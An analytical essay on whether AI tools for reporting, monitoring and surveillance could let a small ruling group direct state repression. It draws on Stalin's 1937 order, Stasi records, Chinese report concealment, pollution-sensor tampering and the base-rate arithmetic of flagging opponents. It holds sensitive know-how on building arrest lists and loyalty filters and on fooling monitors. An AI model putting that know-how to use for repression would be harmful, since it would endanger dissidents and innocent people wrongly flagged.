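# How AI coordination tools could let a small group direct a state's coercive force

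## Why repression has needed many people's cooperation

Governments use force through other people. A president or party committee that wants to imprison its opponents needs police officers to find and hold them, and layers of officials have always passed reports up and instructions down between the leaders and the officers. AI systems can now do some of the officials' work, such as summarising reports, picking people out of surveillance data and sending tasks to officers in the field. Whether this lets a smaller group direct the force of a whole state depends on what all those people were needed for.

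In a hypothetical country, five people control the government and want 100,000 police officers in 200 towns to arrest the government's opponents. The five cannot make the arrests themselves. They do not know most of the opponents' names, they have never met most of the officers, and none of them will be present when an officer has to decide whether to arrest the local pharmacist.

State coercion is the use or threat of force by state bodies such as the police, prisons, security services and the military. Much of it is unrelated to politics, such as the arrest of a burglar. Repression is state coercion that a government uses to prevent or punish political opposition. It can come before or after the opposition shows itself. *Surveillance of Repression* (Andirin, Neggers and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes obstructing public spaces so that no protest forms from beating or arresting protesters.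 The five people are the ruling group, the few who try to direct the state's force, whether or not they hold office lawfully. A unit is a body that applies force locally, such as a police station, a battalion or a detention centre.

### The five steps of direction

Turning five people's wish into arrests in 200 towns takes five steps: units report, the centre decides, the centre assigns tasks, units act, and the centre checks the result. Order No. 00447, which started the largest of the Soviet mass arrest campaigns of 1937 and 1938, contains all five. Gregory's *The Great Terror* follows the order's text almost clause by clause.

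On 3 July 1937, Stalin telegraphed sixty-five regions and gave them five days to list enemies "to be shot". The NKVD, the Soviet secret police, had card files of passport holders, convicts and people expelled from the party, but much of the information it needed was in the regions, in local surveillance records and factory lists. Four weeks later Nikolai Ezhov, the head of the NKVD, gave each region a quota. According to the translated extract of his order in *Mass Repressions*, Ezhov (1937), the quotas were based on data from the regional chiefs, who would also have to carry out the order.

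Deciding took time and staff. Ezhov met Stalin fifteen times in those four weeks, and his deputy wrote the order because Ezhov drafted badly. People who read and draft for a ruler help shape his decisions. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes this pattern in Tang-dynasty China, where emperors used palace eunuchs as messengers to get military orders out faster. The eunuchs came to choose which reports the emperor saw first, and they eventually became more powerful than the chancellor. Niu expects something similar from AI systems that rank documents and draft memos. This expectation rests on analogy, since Niu's data on present-day governments cover how often AI failures become public. Still, it suggests that a ruling group that replaced its secretaries with software could come to depend on the software.

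Assigning tasks meant dividing a national total into local work. Gregory counted quotas of 75,950 executions and 193,000 prison or camp terms, to be met in four months. Regional officials divided their territory into sectors and gave each one an operational group with vehicles, communications and sometimes soldiers. These groups made the arrests, interrogated and routinely tortured the prisoners, wrote up the files, and shot those whom a three-member tribunal had condemned. The order dropped Soviet law's requirement that a prosecutor consent to an arrest.

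So that Moscow could check their work, regions had to report on six fixed days a month, by telegram or in more detail by post. Moscow could not tell from a total in a telegram whether the people counted had done anything. One group leader in a remote Siberian town had arrested a thousand people and complained that he could get through only three cases a day. Yet in under two weeks he submitted 260 cases for execution, when at that rate he would have completed about forty.

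None of this slowed the operation. Ezhov had invited requests for higher quotas, and regional chiefs flooded Moscow with them, afraid that failing to ask would look like inertia or treason. Gregory puts the number shot under the order at 681,000, but this seems to be the toll of all the mass operations together, for which the historian Peter Whitewood gives 683,000. The Dmitriev Affair's *Yezhov's initial quotas for 1st and 2nd category arrests, July 1937* gives Nicolas Werth's count for Order 00447 alone as 387,000 shot out of 767,000 sentenced, which is still five times the original execution quota. The need for many people's cooperation is therefore no safeguard in itself, since the regional chiefs could have delayed the operation but competed to speed it up.

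Hundreds of employees of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, spent decades keeping plans for mass arrests and isolation camps ready for use (Auerbach 1995). On 8 October 1989, as protests spread, the party leader Erich Honecker and the Stasi minister Erich Mielke ordered the plans carried out. Dragu and Gieczewski (2024), citing John Koehler's history of the Stasi, report in *Strength in Numbers?* that the local precincts ignored the order. One Stasi district chief's notebook, which Niemann and Suess discuss, records a growing recognition that month that blind obedience would end in disaster. A unit's guess about what other units will do matters a great deal at such moments, but even with the plans, the staff and the order in place, the leadership still needed the precincts to make the arrests.

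### What the ruling group cannot see

Economists call the difficulty behind both cases the principal–agent problem. A superior (the principal) has trouble getting a subordinate (the agent) to do what the superior wants when the subordinate knows more and has other aims. "Agent" here means a human subordinate, not software.

A ruling group that relies on officers to carry out repression faces problems of hidden information and hidden action. The police in a town know who leads the local opposition, and they may also know which crowds will scatter at a show of force. *Functionaries of Repression* (2025) calls protests that officials cannot control with the tactics they have "ungovernable". Officials who can recognise such protests are more effective at repression, but they are also better placed to defy an order. The ruling group also cannot easily check what officers do. An officer who reports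 that a suspect had already left town may have searched the house, or may have telephoned ahead to warn the suspect. These problems would matter less if officers wanted exactly what the ruling group wants, but they also care about their pay, their safety and the goodwill of their neighbours. *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Origins of Military Dictatorships* (Svolik 2012) opens with David Hume's remark that a despot might drive his subjects like beasts but had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion".

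Dragu and Gieczewski's model shows how much this can cost a ruler. A ruler gives a security service a budget *B*. The service spends an amount *S* on protecting the regime and pockets the rest, and the ruler sees neither the split nor the service's competence, α. The regime survives with probability α*S*. If it falls, the service loses a share γ of what it has pocketed. The service therefore chooses *S* to maximise its expected takings, (*B* − *S*)(1 − γ + γα*S*), which gives

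*S* = *B*/2 − (1 − γ)/(2αγ),

or zero where that figure is negative. Set γ at 1, so that the security chiefs lose everything if the ruler falls. They still pocket half the budget, because if they spent it all on protection they would have nothing left to protect. Let them move some of their money abroad, so that γ drops, and they pocket more. Where corruption is worse, the ruler in the model spends more on security and gets less of it, which makes budgets and headcounts a poor guide to what a police force can do. All this rests on the assumption that the ruler can neither detect nor punish the theft. If AI systems made monitoring cheap and reliable, that is the assumption they would weaken.

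A security service can also turn on the ruler. *Preventive Repression* (Dragu and Przeworski, 2018) models two temptations for the agencies that stop opponents from organising. In what the paper calls politics, the agency uses its influence to enlarge its own share at the ruler's expense. In corruption, it enriches itself without taking from the ruler's share. In the model, the ruler is more likely to survive when politics is the only temptation, because opportunities for corruption distort the agency's incentive to head off threats. East Germany provides an example of a security chief turning on the ruler. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online archive of Stasi records, Stasi chief Erich Mielke sent Egon Krenz, who was challenging the country's leader, Erich Honecker, a report documenting the public's worsening mood the day before the Politburo meeting that removed Honecker. Mielke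 also joined the calls for Honecker to resign.

Fear makes a ruler's information worse. Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, retells the story of the emperor Nero, who concluded that only the Greeks knew how to listen after their cities sent him every available prize for lyre playing. Rulers can't learn much from applause they can command. The dictator's dilemma is that the more people fear a ruler, the less they will say that might displease him, so he knows less about who is against him and has more reason to feel insecure. Like citizens, officials have a motive to keep quiet. Dragu and Gieczewski point out that officials who expect severe punishment hide their failures, so the leader hears good news until disaster arrives. Egorov and Sonin (2024) find it surprising that dictators almost always end up in an information vacuum, surrounded by loyal and incompetent subordinates, when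 they need information so badly.

Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, turn Wintrobe's idea into a model, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose a ruler has a 40 per cent chance of being popular, and a popular ruler always draws a cheering crowd. In a mild regime, an unpopular ruler draws one only 10 per cent of the time, so a cheering crowd raises the chance that he is popular to 87 per cent. In a harsh regime, an unpopular ruler draws one 90 per cent of the time, so a cheering crowd raises the chance to just 43 per cent. The harsh regime's ruler must either send out the security forces against a threat that may not exist, or hold them back and risk losing power. In late 1989 the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceaușescu expected support from a crowd that party officials had assembled for him in Bucharest, but it jeered him, and he was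 dead within four days.

Repression does not always leave the ruler less safe, however. In the model's most repressive regimes, the ruler loses so little by sending out the forces that they do it whatever the crowd does, and survive. In the mildest, applause is informative and the ruler faces no dilemma. Repression leaves rulers less safe only in the regimes between these extremes, and only if they were fairly unlikely to be popular to begin with. Fear does not silence every subordinate, either. On 6 November 1989 the Stasi gave Krenz, the new party leader, a secret report on the public mood that the Bundesarchiv, Germany's federal archive, describes as unsparing. Candour was presumably safer by then, though, because Honecker had fallen three weeks earlier.

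### Counting the supervisors

Rulers respond to all this with supervision, which also takes people. The table shows how many supervisors the invented country's 100,000 officers would need if each supervisor oversaw ten people, and if each oversaw a hundred.

| Layer above the officers | Ten people each | A hundred people each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 3 | 100 | 1 |
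| 4 | 10 | – |
| 5 | 1 | – |
| **Total** | **11,111** | **1,011** |

Software that allowed the wider span would remove 10,100 supervisors, or 91 per cent of them, and cut the number of layers an order passes through from five to three. But the force as a whole, officers included, would shrink by only 9 per cent, from 111,111 people to 101,011.

The calculation leaves out most of what makes supervision hard. A supervisor who works forty hours a week has four hours for each of ten subordinates, but only twenty-four minutes for each of a hundred. Unless software makes up the difference, each subordinate is supervised less. The calculation also leaves out geography. If the flatter force is spread evenly, each town has five supervisors but nobody in charge of that town alone, because each of the ten people in the next layer covers twenty towns. The table also omits jailers, drivers, clerks and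 the technicians needed to run the software. Finally, it counts every supervisor as a loyal observer, though supervisors can also refuse to pass on orders. Removing a supervisor therefore removes someone who might obstruct orders as well as someone who might inform on others.

### Orders, obedience and obstruction

Repression depends on who issues orders, who carries them out and who can stop them, and any one of these can change without the others. In 1937 Stalin and Ezhov issued the orders and thousands of NKVD officers carried them out. Prosecutors could in principle have withheld consent to arrests until an order took that power away. After that, Stalin was the one who could stop the killing, and he did so with a single telegram on 17 November 1938, as an article from the Hoover Institution notes. In East Germany in October 1989, Honecker and Mielke could still issue orders, but the precincts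 would not carry them out and the Politburo could remove Honecker. A system that sends an order to every police officer's phone in a second changes how a ruling group issues orders, but it may not change officers' willingness to obey or a court's power to forbid an arrest.

Seizing power also differs from using power already held. The five people in the invented country start with a paid police force, a chain of command and officers used to obeying it. Plotters outside the government have none of these and must win over the people who do, or stop them from acting. A tool that helps an established government find dissidents may do little for plotters, who would first need access to it. A group might also need very few people to take over a capital but a great many to govern the provinces afterwards.

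The claim examined here is that AI systems for reporting, surveillance and assigning tasks reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruling group needs to direct repression across distant units. The research organisation Forethought has made a broad case that AI could concentrate power in this way. In the modest form of the claim, 1,011 supervisors do the work of 11,111, but 100,000 officers still decide whether to carry out orders. The stronger form requires either machines that replace those officers or surveillance so close that they dare not refuse, and evidence for the modest form does not establish it.

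## How automated reporting changes what the centre knows about its own units

In one of the invented country's 200 towns, an officer goes to arrest the pharmacist but lets him get away. That evening she lies in her report, writing that he had already left. Her supervisor doesn't want to explain a failure, so without lying outright, he reports that the station is working through its list. The district office adds the station's figures to its other totals, and the five people in the capital read that arrests in the region are on schedule.

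Bad news can disappear like this even when most supervisors are fairly honest. If each supervisor passes on four-fifths of the bad news they receive, about half of it gets through three layers of supervisors and about a third gets through five. Cutting layers would therefore improve the ruling group's information, unless supervisors who each oversee a hundred people notice less in the first place.

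### What officials leave out

Omissions are hard to study because the missing material stays in local files. Pan and Chen (2018), in *Concealing Corruption*, avoided this problem by using a leaked archive of emails from the propaganda department of a Chinese prefecture, the level of government between county and province. The department collected citizens' online complaints and was responsible for reporting them to the province. From January to November 2014 it recorded 1,412 complaints and sent 590 of them, or 42 per cent, to the province.

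The department sent up only 17 of the 78 complaints about the prefecture's own wrongdoing, or 22 per cent (the article's text gives 31 per cent, but its counts and its regression both imply 22). It also seems to have protected counties with ties to the prefecture's leaders. It sent up 38 per cent of complaints against counties that at least two leaders came from or had worked in, compared with 50 per cent for other counties. The lower rate for complaints about the prefecture's own wrongdoing remained after Pan and Chen controlled for how important and well-founded the complaints were. The difference between counties is less certain because it is significant only at the 10 per cent level in the regression.

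The department's officials owed their promotions to the prefecture's leaders, who owed theirs to the province. The complaints they sent up were real, but they could protect those leaders by leaving others out. An inspector who finds a false statistic has proof of misconduct, whereas an incomplete selection of true complaints is much harder to punish. In their overall verdicts, only 20 of the department's 643 reports described the public mood as negative, and all 20 used softened phrases such as "tending toward the negative".

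This evidence comes from one prefecture and one channel of communication. Provincial officials may have heard more by telephone, and Pan and Chen cannot prove that the archive is genuine, though its size and complexity make a forgery unlikely. But the prefecture does not look unusual. Its leaders could still rise in party rank and the province's leaders could not, so the prefecture had more reason to hide a scandal than the province had to find one. Pan and Chen found the same in 45 of 54 randomly sampled prefectures.

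Anyone could still read most of the complaints on websites that the prefecture had no power to censor. The province could have read them too, but that would have taken staff. Pan and Chen cite an estimate that finding the strikes mentioned in three years of posts on Sina Weibo, a Chinese social network, would take 2,080 person-hours, or one full-time employee for a year. In 2018 the central government was still building a system to extract such information, and planned to extend it only as far down as the prefectures. Language models could now do much of this sorting. A superior could then see what subordinates had left out of their reports, which is more useful than reading those reports faster.

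### When a machine sends the report

A ruling group can also collect records that no supervisor has edited. In the pharmacist's case, the location record from the officer's car would show whether she drove to his street, and her body camera would show whether she searched the house. Her phone log would show that she rang the pharmacy an hour earlier. A language model could compare these records with her written report and flag the call. It could also read the reports in place of human staff. If each of the 100,000 officers filed one page a day, and a page took two minutes to read, reading a day's reports would take about 417 people eight hours.

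The officer could still have warned the pharmacist through a cousin, and none of these records would show it. Somebody must also tell the language model what to look for. A summary of forty incidents may leave out the phone call because nobody asked about calls. If whoever writes the instructions works for the regional police chief, the chief has much the same opportunity as the prefecture's leaders had.

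The closest natural experiment on replacing officials' reports with machines comes from air pollution monitoring in China. Cities used to count their own "Blue Sky Days", and the central government judged city leaders partly on environmental targets. The economist Lin Yang (2026), in *Discussion of "Strategic Capture of Monitors"*, cites work by Ghanem and Zhang that detected manipulation from the bunching of results at the cutoff for a Blue Sky Day. From 2013 the central government had the provinces pay for a network of about 1,500 automatic monitoring stations in 367 cities.

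In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) studied cities that switched to automatic pollution monitoring on different days. They ran 654 comparisons of readings just before and just after the switch, a method called regression discontinuity. Reported concentrations of PM10, airborne particles up to ten micrometres across, rose immediately by 35 per cent and stayed higher. Actual pollution would not have risen by a third on the day each city switched, so unless the new instruments read higher than the old ones, the jump measures how much the earlier figures had understated pollution. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose, so the public seems to have learned from the change too.

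This is good evidence that automation can correct a large error in a government's information. Its effect on local officials' behaviour looks smaller. Yang cites Axbard and Deng's estimate that real-time monitoring reduced fine-particle pollution by 0.42 to 0.86 micrograms per cubic metre, a small fraction of the level in most Chinese cities at the time.

### When detection deters disobedience

Better information changes a unit's behaviour only if disobedience stops paying. Suppose that a unit gains *b* by disobeying an order, that the centre detects disobedience with probability *q*, and that detection brings a penalty *F*. The unit disobeys when

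*b* > *qF*.

If a unit gains 10 by disobeying and faces a penalty of 100 if caught, a 5 per cent chance of detection makes the expected penalty 5, so the unit disobeys. At 30 per cent the expected penalty is 30, so it complies. The tipping point is the gain divided by the penalty (*b*/*F*), here 10 per cent. A system changes what the unit does only if it moves the chance of detection across that point, so an improvement from 12 to 90 per cent has no effect. The unit acts on the chance of detection it believes it faces, so a camera that officers wrongly think is working deters them as well as a working one.

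Now let the unit tamper with the sensor. Tampering costs it *c* and lowers the chance of detection from *q* to *r*. It will disobey and tamper when

*b* > *c* + *rF*.

| Situation | Expected cost of disobeying | Unit's choice when *b* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak monitoring, *q* = 5% | 5 | Disobeys |
| Strong monitoring, *q* = 30% | 30 | Complies |
| Strong monitoring, but tampering is possible with *c* = 2 and *r* = 5% | 7 | Disobeys and tampers |
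| The same, after inspections of the sensor raise *r* to 10% | 12 | Complies |

A unit that tampers with its sensor behaves no better than it did under weak monitoring, but the centre is worse informed, because the sensor now falsely reports that all is well. If tampering is easy and leaves no trace, so that *r* is zero, even an enormous penalty won't deter it. The centre therefore needs people it can trust to protect the sensor.

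China's pollution monitoring stations were automatic, but city environmental bureaus still maintained them, and officials found several ways to tamper with the readings. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) describes officials spraying water near the sensors to lower the readings. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, sometimes took it out when the readings became suspiciously low, and put it back when pollution rose.

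In 2016 the central government took maintenance of nearly 1,500 monitoring stations away from the cities. It did not have enough professional staff to do the work itself, so it hired six private firms. As precautions, the contracts gave each firm cities scattered across several provinces, which made local friendships less likely, and had the environment ministry pay the operating costs so that no city paid its own monitor.

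The cities gave the firms other contracts. Before the reform, the chance that a city had given a contract to the firm later assigned to monitor it was 12.5 per cent. After the reform, that chance rose by 16.6 percentage points. The increase came from cities whose leaders were young enough for another promotion, and Fisman and colleagues found no effect where the leaders were too old. After a city signed such a contract, the monitoring stations recorded a fall in pollution that satellites did not. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that collusion in these cities undid between 65 and 130 per cent of what the reform had achieved.

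The cities' response shows how measurements can be gamed. Penalties for air pollution fell among firms within 15 kilometres of a station and rose among firms 30 to 45 kilometres away, which tended to be smaller and cleaner. An official in Beijing who looked only at the readings would have seen a city improving, even though it had eased enforcement against the polluters that mattered most.

Yang doubts that the evidence for collusion is this clear. The satellite data average pollution over squares ten kilometres wide, so a city that moved its polluters a few kilometres from a station would produce the same pattern without touching the sensor. A city might also hire a firm because the firm already has technicians there. The contracts were fairly small, and Yang asks why a firm would risk its national contract to win one. These are reasonable doubts about the size of the effect, but some firms'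 employees did take the risk. Yang describes a 2018 case in the city of Linfen in which environmental officials and a contractor's staff blocked air inlets, sprayed sensors and pointed electric fans at them, lowering readings by 30 to 50 per cent. The authorities detained 16 people, and a former director received a two-year prison sentence.

Yang also gives the outsourcing reform more credit. A city that ran its own stations could tamper with the readings for free, but after the reform it had to win over an outside firm with contracts, which raised *c* in the notation above. On that view, the centre gained something from both automation and outsourcing, even though neither gave it readings it could simply trust.

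### How far this carries over to the police

Particles in the air can be measured, and satellite data provide at least a rough independent check. Reports of repression can seldom be checked in this way. A camera can show that officers arrested a man, but the evidence on whether he was organising against the government often comes from the same officers. The Siberian group leader who submitted far more cases in 1937 than he could have completed did well on the figures that Moscow collected. A live video feed might have shown Moscow that he was cutting corners, but it would not have shown which prisoners were opponents.

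Citizens' complaints can reveal officers who use more force than the ruling group wants. They reveal much less about leniency and quiet sabotage, which worry the group more during a crackdown. A family may well complain that the police tortured its son, but a suspect will not report the officer who tipped him off.

Pan and Chen's data include violence by local enforcers. The propaganda department told the province about a complaint that a police station chief had led his staff in torturing suspects into confessing, but withheld one alleging that around ten city management police in another county had beaten citizens. Pan and Chen also note that a prefecture's police, like its propaganda department, answer mainly to the prefecture's own government. State security is one of the few services controlled more by superiors one level up. The findings on concealment should therefore apply fairly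 well to ordinary police but less well to secret police, who have less reason to please local leaders and may also be powerful enough to pursue their own aims.

The comparison is weakest on punishment. A central government can jail an environmental official at little risk to itself. Disciplining a battalion is more dangerous, especially if the ruling group relies on that battalion for protection, and it requires another armed unit willing to carry it out. Automated monitoring would help a ruling group detect disobedience, but the group may learn that several units are unreliable and still be unable to do anything about it.

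Even so, monitoring should work well for tasks where an outsider can check the physical facts, such as whether a patrol reached a checkpoint or whether a prison still holds as many people as its staff report. The evidence from pollution monitoring suggests that a centre could catch false reports about these tasks. Software could replace many of the supervisors who now do that checking, though it would also leave a record of the ruling group's orders.

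### Status reports written with AI

Language models can help the people who write reports as well as those who read them. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI describes banning a ChatGPT account linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user had asked ChatGPT to polish periodic status reports on "cyber special operations", covert campaigns to harass critics of the Chinese Communist Party and influence opinion abroad. In October 2025 the user also asked for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who later became prime minister, but ChatGPT refused. Later that month the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign.

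One of the reports recorded more than 50,000 posts by the user's unit on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of these had drawn more than 300 shares or comments. OpenAI looked for traces of the campaign against Takaichi and found YouTube videos with no more than four views each. A superior who read only the number of posts would have badly overestimated what the unit was achieving.

But the user did write down the poor engagement figures and the platforms' removal of almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, so polishing a report does not necessarily hide its bad news. We don't know what the user's superiors eventually read or what they made of it. OpenAI could match some of the claims to real posts but could not prove or disprove all of them, and a unit describing its own success to its superiors has a reason to exaggerate.

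Nothing in this case suggests that AI reduced the number of people involved. One of the reports claimed that 300 operators in the user's province worked on these campaigns, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The user claimed that the province's teams had experimented with Chinese language models that they ran themselves. If these claims are accurate, AI was helping a large staff do more work.

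Criminals have taken AI-assisted supervision further. The same publication describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to produce daily reports on its victims. An excerpt lists each victim's status, the staff assigned, and an estimate of how much money the scammers could eventually extract. ChatGPT also translated messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. A state security service that recruits in one region and operates in another also has to supervise people whose language its managers do not speak.

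OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes another case, in which accounts, probably from China, used ChatGPT to edit work reports and help design systems for monitoring social media. These users may not have worked for a security service. Together, the cases show that people running covert campaigns use language models for internal paperwork, but not whether the paperwork became more truthful.

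### Monitoring officials for loyalty

A ruling group may want to know what its officials think as well as what they do. Reuters' *Musk’s DOGE using AI to snoop on U.S. federal workers, sources say* (2025) described an alleged case involving the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team led by Elon Musk that cut staff and spending across the US federal government. According to two unnamed sources, Trump administration officials told some government employees that DOGE was using AI to search communications in at least one agency, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), for hostility to President Trump and his agenda. A third source, familiar with the EPA, said staff had heard that the search covered "anti-Trump or anti-Musk language".

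Reuters could not independently confirm that anyone was using AI this way. The EPA responded that it was looking at AI to improve "agency functions and administrative efficiencies", but that it was not using AI "as it makes personnel decisions in concert with DOGE". That denial concerns hiring and firing and does not directly address whether AI was monitoring employees' messages. DOGE did not respond to Fortune's request for comment (*Musk’s DOGE reportedly deploys AI to monitor federal workers for anti-Trump sentiment*, 2025). The story is best treated as an allegation from people who had heard about the system, since none of the quoted sources says they operated it.

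The rumour could have had much of the system's effect. According to one of Reuters' sources, a manager warned staff to be careful about what they said, typed and did. In the inspection condition, such a warning raises employees' estimate of the chance of detection, whatever the real chance is. Giving the warning is free and doesn't require anybody to read employees' email.

If a ruling group did build a loyalty filter, its mistakes would weaken it. Suppose the filter flags 30 per cent of disloyal officials and, by misreading jokes and quotations, 25 per cent of loyal ones. Write *e* for the rate at which it flags the loyal. An official who will face punishment anyway in a quarter of cases has less to lose by being disloyal, and disloyalty pays when

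*b* > (*q* − *e*)*F*.

With the earlier gain of 10 and penalty of 100, the right-hand side is only 5. The official has reason to be disloyal even though the filter catches as many disloyal people as the monitoring that previously made officials obey.

Officials can also avoid the filter by keeping their opinions off government computers. Hostile messages would become rarer, and the ruling group might conclude that its staff had become more loyal. The officials most likely to do this are those with something serious to hide, such as a plan to ignore an order. The filter would still catch people who grumble, including some who would be willing to tell their superiors that a policy was failing.

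## How surveillance systems select people for police action

A small group ruling from the capital needs names before it can order arrests. In the purges of 1937, Stalin's government relied on regional chiefs for many of its names, which gave those chiefs a say in who was killed. A ruling group that could draw up its own lists would depend less on what the local police know and choose to report.

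### From records to a list

To draw up a list, staff combine different offices' databases, identify the person behind each record, and give each person a score. They then choose a threshold and send the police the names of everyone who scores above it.

The government of the invented country may already hold the pharmacist's identity-card photograph, business licence and phone records in different offices. It may also have footage of an unnamed man at a demonstration. Facial recognition software measures the face in the footage and compares it with the identity-card photographs. If it finds the right match, the police have the man's name, his address and the numbers he rings. A scoring program might give him 30 points for attending the demonstration and 25 for ringing a known organiser. His total of 55 would put him on the list if the threshold were 50, but not if it were 60.

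*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six surveillance systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. Moscow's metro introduced one of them, Sfera, so that passengers could pay fares with their faces. Sfera also draws on passport, public-service and local government databases. Because it already had people's faces and names, the police could use it to find protesters. By 2022 they had detained 141 Moscow residents for taking part in protests after Sfera identified them.

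The scoring can be crude. The police platform in Xinjiang, for instance, was reportedly used to select people for detention by simple rules rather than machine-learning predictions. Joining databases also spreads their mistakes. The American company Flock Safety runs a network of number-plate cameras that connects to national police databases. Sania and colleagues cite reports that many such databases are routinely out of date or wrong.

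### Known suspects and unknown opponents

Many people who had previously protested in Moscow reported that police arrested them before major holidays, when no protest was planned. The police had a list of people who had already opposed the government, so they only needed to locate them, not predict who might oppose it.

Facial recognition suits the task of finding wanted people because an officer can check each match. If cameras compare a million passengers with photographs of 1,000 wanted people and wrongly match one passenger in 100,000, they produce ten false alarms. An officer can resolve most of these by looking at a passport.

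Screening a whole population for unknown opponents is much harder. An officer can confirm that a woman bought a megaphone, but no document will show whether she means to organise a strike. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, accept that AI can help authoritarian governments recognise known individuals, filter predictable content and sort leads for human staff. They consider large-scale judgements about people with no record a different kind of task, which AI performs far less reliably.

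The two tasks overlap, because cameras can identify a previously unknown opponent once he joins a demonstration. The Moscow metro's surveillance system identified the activist Nikolay Glukhin after he demonstrated alone in 2019, and in 2023 he won a case over it at the European Court of Human Rights. A government that identifies everyone at a first protest may be able to prevent a second without predicting anything, but it will have failed to prevent the first.

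### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that any government screening for opponents faces an "autocrat's calibration dilemma". A low threshold for flagging people leads it to punish many innocent people and risk a backlash, while a high threshold causes it to miss real opponents. The dilemma is severe because opponents are rare.

Three numbers determine what the list looks like. Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of opponents that the system flags. Specificity, *c*, is the share of everyone else that it correctly leaves alone. The base rate, *p*, is the share of the population who are opponents. The share of flagged people who really are opponents is then

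*sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)).

In a city of one million people with 100 real opponents, a system with 99 per cent sensitivity and 99 per cent specificity would flag 99 of the opponents. It would also wrongly flag 1 per cent of the other 999,900 people, or 9,999. Fewer than one in a hundred of the people flagged would be opponents, even though the system classifies 99 per cent of the population correctly.

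Anastasopoulos and Lian make the same calculation with ten opponents in a million people, and conclude that no amount of processing power can change the result. Processing power cannot change the base rate, but it can change the system's accuracy. If specificity rises to 99.99 per cent in the earlier example while sensitivity stays at 99 per cent, the system flags the same 99 opponents and only about 100 other people, so about half of those flagged are opponents.

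A government could reach 99.99 per cent specificity just by raising the threshold, but it would then miss more opponents. The table shows how many, assuming the scores of opponents and of everyone else follow bell curves of the same width. The second row is the system with 99 per cent sensitivity and specificity, and the last row is a better system that puts the two groups' scores further apart.

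| System and threshold | Opponents flagged | Opponents missed | Others flagged | Opponents' share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, low | 100 | 0 | 99,990 | 0.1% |
| Original, medium | 99 | 1 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Original, high | 82 | 18 | 100 | 45% |
| Original, very high | 65 | 35 | 10 | 87% |
| Better system, high | 99 | 1 | 100 | 50% |

Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that someone must still choose a threshold for the better system, but that choice involves a much smaller trade-off. The original system has to miss 17 more opponents to cut its false positives from 9,999 to 100, whereas the better one misses only one opponent in total with 100 false positives. Better AI could therefore make the dilemma small enough for a ruler to ignore without removing it.

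It is unclear whether any system could reach 99.99 per cent specificity at spotting political intentions, and a government would struggle to find out, because measuring specificity requires a group of people known to be loyal. Police files record arrests and suspicions, so a system trained and tested on them may score well by repeating the police's prejudices. Amsterdam tested SlimmeCheck, its system for detecting welfare fraud, and found that it was more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants. The city abandoned it after a series of bias audits. Testing a system for detecting disloyalty would be harder because disloyalty, unlike welfare fraud, often leaves no evidence for an investigator to check until the person acts.

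### Screening people more than once

Testing the flagged people again with a second system could remove most of those flagged by mistake. If the second system is just as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, it keeps 98 of the 99 opponents and only about 100 of the 9,999 others, so two ordinary systems together would match a single system that is far more accurate.

It is hard to find a second system whose mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. A man who repairs phones for a living might use forty handsets a month, so any system that relies on phone records is likely to flag him. If the second system repeats half of the first one's mistakes, about 5,000 innocent people stay on the list. The government needs a different source of information, and the best one may be a neighbour or local officer who knows that the man repairs phones.

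Screening the population repeatedly puts more innocent people on the list if a single alert is enough to add someone. If the original system, with 99 per cent specificity, screened everyone monthly and its errors were independent from month to month, it would flag about 114,000 innocent people at least once in a year. At 99.99 per cent specificity, it would still flag about 1,200.

Human checks can catch some of these mistakes, but they take time. If an officer needs two working days to look into each name, the original list of 10,098 people takes about 78 officer-years, and the shorter list of 199 takes one and a half. A force of 2,000 officers could finish the longer list in two weeks if they did no other work.

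Staff under pressure can also check names so quickly that they correct almost no errors. Lavender, an Israeli military system, recommended people in Gaza as targets, and about 10 per cent of its identifications were wrong. The Israeli military stated that analysts verified each target against international law and its own rules. According to investigative reports that Sania and colleagues cite, analysts spent 20 seconds on each target and checked only that the person was male. At that speed, one person could check the 10,098 names in 56 hours. Lavender selected people for military attack rather than arrest, but a police force with a quota would be under similar pressure.

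### When opponents adapt

Opponents who learn what a system looks for can stop doing it or hide it. In Hong Kong, protesters used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras, and some Russian activists tried make-up designed to confuse facial recognition. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that a model trained on last month's slang and routes predicts poorly once people change them.

If half of the 100 opponents leave their phones at home, and the system flags only one in ten of those who do, it finds about 55 opponents instead of 99, while still flagging 9,999 other people. A better algorithm may not find the opponents who were missed, because the records it would need don't exist.

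An organiser who evades surveillance by giving up her phone and not posting in public will recruit fewer people, so surveillance can weaken a movement without identifying its members. A government can also treat evasion as suspicious. Lavender was more likely to identify people as targets if they changed phones and addresses every few months, which many innocent people do in a war. Such a rule may catch more opponents, but it also produces more false positives.

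### A ruler who does not mind punishing innocents

The calibration dilemma assumes that punishing innocent people harms the ruler in some way. Let *V* be the value to the ruler of arresting one real opponent, and *C* the harm to the ruler of arresting one innocent person. Arresting everyone on the original list benefits the ruler when 99*V* is greater than 9,999*C*, or when *V* is more than 101 times *C*. With the better system, *V* only has to be slightly greater than *C*. Stalin's quotas suggest that some rulers set *C* very low and treat false positives mostly as a waste of police time.

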